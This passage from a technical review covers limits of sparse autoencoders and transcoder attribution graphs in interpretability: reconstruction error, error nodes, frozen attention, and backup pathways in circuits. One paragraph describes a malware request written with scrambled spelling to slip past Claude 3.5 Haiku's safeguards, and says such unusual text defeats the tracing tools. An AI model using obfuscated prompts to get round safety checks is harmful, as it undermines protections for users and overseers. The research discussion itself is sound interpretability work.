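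Engels and colleagues next tried to predict the whole error vector by fitting a matrix B so that Bx came close to x − x̂. This explained 15% to 72% of the error, and less for SAEs that were wider or had more active features. They summarise the result as about half, but Shi and colleagues note that the score averages over the entries of the vector without weighting them by variance, so it isn't strictly a share of the total error.

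Shrinkage alone does not explain this result. If an SAE returned every activation 10% too short, the error would be 0.1x and B would predict it perfectly. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity of 1. The reconstructions for Gemma 2 were about 10% too short, but the measured similarity was only about 0.5.

The prediction splits every activation into three parts:

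x = SAE(x) + linear error + nonlinear error,

where the linear error is Bx and the nonlinear error is whatever remains. As SAEs got wider, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell a little, and allowing more active features also reduced it.

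For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 60 active features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted formula for the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317). By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million reduces the FVU from about 31% to 22%, and no width takes it below 18.6%. The wide SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as the narrow ones, and multiplying a narrow SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a wide SAE's error well.

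To test whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each, choosing an original SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new SAE for the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear error, and its features were about five percentage points easier for a language model to explain. These small differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer learnable features, but not that it contains none.

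Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on the SAE reconstruction plus either the linear error or the nonlinear error. Each addition lowered the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, with the linear error perhaps helping slightly more than expected. The part of the activation that wider SAEs fail to capture therefore affects the model's predictions.

### High scores for poor descriptions

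Several studies from 2026 show that a sparse autoencoder can have a good reconstruction score and still give a poor description. The simplest reason is that FVU gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction.

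An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU of everything else.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything else made up only about 0.11% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to reproduce 33% of this remainder, or about 0.04% of the total variance, so their explained variance could still be 99.96%. Across the models they studied, standard SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the remainder unexplained.

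To reduce the error, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This cut the unexplained content by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of the error has some other cause.

This problem barely affects the findings of Engels and colleagues. In the SAEs they used, the error outside the dominant direction was only about 2–5% higher, in relative terms, than the overall error. It was about twice the overall error in Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs from Google. In Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the overall error until Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with extreme activations.

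Even an accurate FVU is little evidence of whether an SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each sample from about 20 of them, using some directions far more often than others. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time.

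How many of the true directions an SAE recovers depends heavily on its design and can't be inferred from explained variance. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

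Real features are probably correlated in ways that random directions are not, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on real activations while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. On average, these partly frozen SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on a test of how well a language model could explain their features. Full training can still help. Shi and colleagues cite a test on the Mary-and-John task in which an SAE with random, frozen directions was much worse than a trained one at controlling the model's answer.

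An SAE can also learn a feature's direction but never activate it when the feature is present. In a small artificial setting, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that this happened for 9% of the matched features in a well-trained SAE and for up to 77% in a degraded one. Comparing only directions would have counted all of these features as successes.

Researchers also want to use features in combination, for example to predict what happens when they remove five at once. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed hundreds of subsets of them and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They checked how well the sum of the features' individual effects predicted the effect of removing each subset.

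Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, using 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours. Predictions were not noticeably worse on prompts where the SAE left a larger reconstruction error. The correlation between the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and how often the sum got the direction of the change wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01. FVU's correlation with how much was lost by choosing the wrong subset was between 0.01 and 0.03.

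Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so their experiment measured how features interact in later layers. Features could interact in this way even if the SAE had no reconstruction error. The features do have some value as units, because their effects added up better than those of randomly rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour tested. For most of these behaviours, adding the individual effects also ranked subsets of features well. Addition did much worse when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with up to 16 feature directions at once, leaving 64% of the variation unexplained. Including pairs of features reduced this to 39%.

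### What the error might consist of

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + mistakes the SAE introduces.

Dense structure means anything in the activations that a small number of directions can't represent, including noise.

Unlearned features most plausibly explain the linear error, which shrinks as SAEs gain features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, SAEs learned the frequent features and left out the rare ones, which suggests that the missing features tend to be rare. This matters for detecting unusual behaviour, which may depend on rare features. But unlearned features don't easily explain an error that stays the same size while the number of features grows many times over.

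A curved structure in a model's representations might cause some reconstruction error. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. If only one feature can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced features leave up to 15% of the point's squared length unexplained, and eighty leave up to 0.15%. Four features could reproduce every point exactly if two could be active at once, so the error comes from the limit on active features as well as from the curve. If the structure varied in ten independent ways instead of one, halving the gaps between features would take about 1,000 times as many features.

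In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated each layer's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways activations vary locally. These and related measures were better than layer depth alone at predicting how quickly error fell as SAE width increased.

Because intrinsic dimension and curvature vary together in real models, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. On these surfaces, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width. This is good evidence that geometry makes some layers harder to reconstruct than others. It is weaker evidence for an error floor that remains at any width, because most of the Gemma layers had SAEs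 of only two widths, too few to estimate the floor. Shi and colleagues also point out that curvature alone doesn't imply a floor, and in the circle example the error keeps falling as features are added.

In older SAEs, the encoder causes part of the reconstruction error. Bal kept the features that an SAE trained with the λ penalty had selected and adjusted only their strengths. This closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by 22.5% on average, whereas a TopK SAE's strengths hardly changed. In a similar test, Gao and colleagues closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

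Newer SAEs have less shrinkage, so improving the encoder reduces their error less. Engels and colleagues kept the feature directions of some Gemma SAEs and replaced the encoder with a search for a better combination of features for each activation. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

This fits poorly with their own account of the nonlinear error. In a separate experiment, they fed an SAE its own reconstructions and added known amounts of noise before or after the SAE. The results suggested that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. If so, either the mistakes are in the learned directions, which the search did not change, or the search makes similar mistakes. But the method failed when they replaced the SAE's reconstructions with sums of random vectors, so it isn't clear how reliable it is on real activations.

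The error may be noise that nobody needs to explain. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions give a lower loss than the original activations. The discarded part is perpendicular to the direction in which the model's prediction is most sensitive, and removing it causes the improvement, so in this SAE, at least, some of the error makes text prediction worse.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to what matters for prediction. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once. Shi and colleagues describe a larger mismatch from a 2026 report by Gurnee and others, in which one component held only 6–7% of the variance of a model's concept vectors. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared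 with 5% for swapping the rest, which held more than 90% of the variance.

That mismatch can also weaken the noise explanation, because an error with little variance may have a large effect. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues isolated raised the loss, and they could predict between 4% and 14% of this error from SAEs on the components that feed into the layer, so it is not pure noise in ordinary SAEs. The *ScopeSAE* result is better evidence that some error is dispensable, but it relies on average loss. Like IIA, average loss can hide a part of the activation that matters on only a few inputs.

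## Error nodes and missing attention in attribution graphs

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers have to connect features from many layers, and each layer adds its own reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then drew a graph of the model's computation with a node for every active feature and an error node for every reconstruction error. An error node marks where unexplained activity enters the computation, but nobody knows what that activity represents.

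Marks and colleagues looked for the circuit that chooses the verb in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. They acknowledge that this comparison is biased against neurons, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron can.

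They therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage. The errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in activations. Errors in the residual stream probably matter more because the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier components, so an error there can lose information from all of them.

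### Transcoders and replacement models

Another weakness of SAE graphs is that the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active, because a nonlinear MLP sits between the features of one layer and those of the next. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

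Anthropic's method for doing this is called circuit tracing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

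ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers m ≤ ℓ of W_dec(m→ℓ) a(m).

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

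A replacement model is a copy of the network in which transcoder features replace the MLPs and attention runs as usual. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, so later features receive inputs unlike those in their training data, and the errors can compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token in 50% of cases. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

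### The local replacement model

A replacement model that matches the original network half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original network on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps at their recorded values. The input to every feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

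The attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) is how strongly t responds to it. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so in the words of Ameisen and colleagues they "pop out of nowhere".

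One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote each word's first letter. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

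The choice of output also limits what a graph covers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already holds 95% of the probability. The graph leaves out computation that affects only less likely tokens. Researchers can also trace a different quantity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations.

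### Why an exact output match is not enough

By construction, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network on the prompt. If an MLP's real output is y and the transcoder predicts ŷ, the error node adds y − ŷ, so the total is y. The match would be just as exact with an untrained transcoder, or with one that always predicted zero, in which case the error nodes would supply the MLP's entire output.

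A small error on one input does not show that the transcoder computes the same function as the MLP. Suppose part of an MLP squares its input and the transcoder doubles it. For an input of 3, the real output is 9, the transcoder gives 6 and the error node adds the missing 3. If the input rises to 4, the error node still adds 3, so the local replacement model gives 8 + 3 = 11, while the real output is 16. A transcoder that tripled its input would have no error at 3 but would still give 12 instead of 16 at 4.

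Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed a feature in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the local replacement model lacks the network's rescaling steps.

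In another test, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and checked whether later features changed as predicted from the graph. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. This is decent evidence that the graphs reflect something real, but the test was easy to pass. The attention patterns were frozen in the original model too, so effects that work by redirecting attention could not lower the correlation. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that direct effects between features are almost certain to match the predictions under these conditions, so the test really only checks indirect effects.

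The numerical example went wrong because the transcoder's slope differed from the MLP's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared these slopes in real models, using the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. It found that some transcoder features, called "neuron features", closely copy a single neuron's input and output directions. These features accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's, and the other features agreed much less. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's slopes at least as well as the full transcoder did.

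Attribution graphs built from SAEs can also fail because an intervention changes which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with TopK SAEs on small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, although the usual graph assumes that this set stays the same. On the main pair of SAEs, the graph's predictions of how the features would change had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score and picked the top k again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

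These better predictions of the features gave worse predictions of the model's choice of verb. Li traced this to the features that switched on or off, which together implied a larger change in the activation than the model makes. Since the activation is always the reconstruction plus the error, the error must also have changed, offsetting part of the change implied by the features. A graph that treats the error as a constant leaves out this offset. The problem may be less severe with other kinds of dictionary. In a pair of SAEs without a top-k cutoff, features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, compared with 73–84% in the TopK pairs.

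### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from a matrix A of direct influence. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then scale the weights of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s.

Influence can also pass through intermediate nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

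B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on.

The graph completeness score is the weighted share of inputs to the graph's nodes that do not come from error nodes. Each node's weight is its influence on the output, and the output itself has weight 1. The graph replacement score is the weighted share of paths from the start of the graph to the output that begin at the prompt and so avoid every error node. Both scores are 1 if there are no errors.

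Take a graph with a single feature. It gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from an error node. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature, 0.1 directly from the prompt and 0.2 from a second error node. The feature's influence on the output is 0.7, so

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.7) = 0.80.

For the replacement score, the prompt's influence on the output is 0.1 directly and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 through the feature:

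replacement = 0.1 + 0.56 = 0.66.

The remaining 0.34 starts at the error nodes, with 0.2 going straight to the output and 0.14 passing through the feature. Longer paths widen the gap between the scores. In a chain of five steps where each node takes 0.2 of its input from an error node, completeness is still 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

The same gap appears in real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ameisen and colleagues made another graph for this prompt with per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. Its completeness score was similar, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which on a different prompt averaged 3.7 steps, compared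 with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, so path length could explain most of the difference in replacement scores.

A shorter path can be less accurate. For an analogy about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapsed them all into features at the first layer. If the original network does pass the information along step by step, the cross-layer graph gets the better score by leaving out real steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

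Taking absolute values can also overstate how much of a feature's input is explained. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one known source, −10 from another and +1 from an error node. The error's share of the input is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so the feature counts as about 95% explained. But the known inputs cancel out, so the feature is active only because of the error.

A replacement model that predicts text better does not necessarily get better graph scores. In a report published on Neuronpedia, Shabalin, Piotrowski and three colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a linear shortcut to each transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but did not generally improve the replacement score.

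### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. They count everything removed as error when they score the pruned graph. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, while completeness falls by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. Default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

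Some nodes may never enter the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. Ameisen and colleagues discuss simplified diagrams that show only part of the pruned graph. They deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem", and don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. The full graph's completeness score therefore does not apply to the diagram that readers see.

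*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) makes the graphs of long conversations smaller by averaging activations over each speaker's turn. Its SAE failed to reproduce 9.7% of the averaged activations, compared with 16.2% for an ordinary SAE on individual tokens. But the 9.7% excludes the detail of individual tokens, which averaging discards before the SAE is applied, so the graphs don't necessarily leave out less. The turn-averaged SAE's error on single tokens was larger than the activations themselves.

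### Refusals and suppressed features

In some attribution graphs, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but the researchers could not trace them back to anything in the request.

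A transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose, so this weakness affects some of the cases that matter most for safety. It also occurs with less unusual prompts. In their part of the five-organisation report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that in many cases error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

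Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity needs explaining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but those features aren't in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including every feature active on at least one of the two prompts.

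This works only if the researcher can guess a suitable comparison. Ameisen and colleagues also suggested looking for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. Li's method predicts this for the next layer, although rerunning the model was faster in Li's timings. A graph that included these features would still miss cases where either of two features is enough to suppress a third, because removing just one of them would leave the third inactive.

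### Why an attention head looks where it does

Frozen attention patterns leave a different kind of gap, which the graph scores don't measure. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. An attention head has copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the head attended to that token. The likely reason is that "Sally" came after the earlier "Aunt", and that information lies entirely in the frozen attention pattern. Both scores still count the direct edge from the prompt to the output as fully explained because it avoids every error node.

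Missing attention also limits the graphs for multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks option B as the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that missing attention made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fixed this a few months later. Before the weights are normalised, the score that a head gives to a position is

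score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking, x_k is the stream at the position it might look at, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each stream vector is a sum of SAE features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the product gives a list of interactions between pairs of these parts, and the largest ones suggest why the head looked where it did. There are nine combinations of features, bias and error, and five of them involve an error.

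Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. This is hard to work out with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, but this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear. They also tried two methods without SAEs on the residual stream, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

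In the Aunt Sally example, the new method showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads could attend to, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

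In another example, they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, features at the word "banana" strongly influenced later features that represented the statement as plausible or as contradictory. The cases differed mainly in which heads carried the influence. One group responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and another when they didn't. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads into a single edge and takes their attention patterns as given would omit the comparison that decides the answer.

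Explaining a head's score for one position doesn't fully explain its attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score for "Sally" is high or because something has lowered the other scores. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for all positions, but they have no automatic way to identify the important negative effects. They also left the role of word order in the Aunt Sally example for later work.

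*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a method for breaking attention itself into simpler parts. It replaces an attention layer with many more heads, only a few of which are active for each token. Each new head copies information along a single direction, which makes it easier to see what the head moves. But groups of these heads share query and key computations much like those of an original head, so it may be no easier to see why they attend to particular tokens. A large share of Lorsa's parameters also did nothing, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that better initialization sharply reduced this share.

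*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* addresses more directly how attention chooses positions. The method splits the joint query-key space into a few interpretable parts. In language models, some of these parts match categories of meaning, and others track which items belong together. This could make attention scores easier to explain, but it doesn't reduce the reconstruction errors in the rest of the graph.

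### Whether the same graph appears twice

If a graph describes the network and not just the tools used to draw it, repeating the analysis with different examples or a newly trained transcoder should give a similar graph. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built SAE circuits for Gemma-2-2B from two random samples of prompts. For toxic text, about 77% of the edges in either circuit appeared in both, and for sycophancy, 58% did. The steering directions calculated from the circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The circuits therefore seem better suited to finding an overall direction than to showing that a particular connection exists.

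Changing the training run has a larger effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and checked which features had a close match in another run. With 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a match, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%. Features without a match aren't necessarily wrong, since two transcoders can divide up the same computation in different ways. Two graphs with equally good scores can therefore consist largely of different nodes.

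Some of this disagreement may come from the rule that decides which features count as active. Li transferred SAE graphs between training runs and found that they lost a lot when each run kept only its own active features. Most of the loss was in features that had just missed the cutoff. A connection that seems missing from the second graph may therefore still be present in features the graph doesn't show.

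Neuron features were stable, and across 13 public transcoders they made up roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. Researchers might therefore be able to use the neurons themselves instead of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result on Gemma 3 4B, but after they added a trained linear correction to the most active neurons, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, so part of what transcoders reproduce seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

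If an attribution graph includes every neuron, its replacement score is exactly 1 because no error remains for error nodes to represent. The graph is then as complicated as the MLPs it was meant to explain, and it still takes the attention patterns as given.

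## Parallel and backup pathways in circuits

An explanation with no reconstruction error can still omit a cause if the network has more than one way to produce the same answer. Researchers usually decide whether a component matters by ablating it and seeing what changes. If two components can do the same job, ablating either one alone changes little, so both can look unimportant. This problem became well known through the study of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences, a task called indirect object identification (IOI).

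### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the model's answer using path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one attention head's input to a chosen destination with the input it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names. If this sharply reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, the connection mattered. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on.

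Wang and colleagues used the term "name mover heads" for the three name-copying heads that did most to raise the score of the correct name. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on that name. Four "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

To check whether they had missed any name mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the three known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated for the loss. The researchers then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and picked out eight heads that now had a sizeable direct effect and no other known role. The circuit's 26 heads include these eight, which are called backup name mover heads.

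The backups are partly active in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation and measured what the eight backup heads write directly to the output. The heads added 0.57 to the right name's lead before the ablation and 1.68 after it. The lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this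 the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Such compensation is generally called self-repair.

Late MLP layers accounted for another part of the repair. They often lower the logit of the model's most likely token, and after an ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Unlike a pure backup, which acts only when something fails, these MLPs also affect the output on normal inputs, so an explanation that omits them leaves out part of the ordinary computation.

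Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the separate parts of self-repair on the IOI task:

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling effect.

Researchers ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.51 came from backup responses, 0.32 from heads that stopped suppressing the right name, and the rest from the rescaling step before the logits.

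Larger models recovered less after ablation. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. In a test with a larger ablation, Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads in the 12-billion model from responding, and the loss grew by about 0.30 logits, so backups still mattered at that size. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in that model, compared with one in the 1-billion model. The backups in large models may therefore be harder to list, even though their net effect is smaller.

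Later layers can compensate for an ablation without acting as a backup. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's contributions during ordinary use in five of seven model families. These contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and each layer corrected more when the layer before it had contributed more. Ablating a layer in such a model should leave the next layer with less to undo, which would reduce the damage even without a backup pathway. GPT-2 is the model whose backups researchers know best, but it does not show this pattern, so it may be unrepresentative.

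### The incompleteness score

A circuit can be faithful without its backups, which is why Wang and colleagues also used the incompleteness score. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs alone, and F(M) the same figure for the full model M. For any set K of components in the circuit, the score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with K ablated. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every possible K.

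If a circuit includes the name movers but not their backups, the score is high when K is the set of name movers, because the model can still copy the name without them and the circuit can't. Ablating the name movers only in the model would cause a small drop in performance, which a researcher could easily misread as evidence that the name movers don't matter.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit would therefore be the better one if judged only on faithfulness, but ablating whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete.

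Testing every K is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and scoring each one means running the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and a greedy search that adds one head to K at a time. The full circuit did well on the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly as the full one on the greedy search.

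The greedy search found one set that combined two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret such mixtures. A high score therefore shows that the circuit and the model differ, but it doesn't identify what the circuit is missing. Low scores on a sample of subsets are weak evidence of completeness, since the sample may not include the worst subsets.

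### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The method used to find a circuit can also leave it incomplete. Researchers often compare a model's run on a clean input with its run on a corrupted one, which is changed slightly so that the right answer is different. Noising replaces a component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, while denoising restores the clean value in the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the two methods can find different components, depending on how the components combine.

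Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrated this with a one-layer model in which two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a component B. They gave B one of three rules:

- AND: B = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1)
- OR: B = 1 − ReLU(1 − A₁ − A₂)
- ADDER: B = ReLU(A₁ + A₂)

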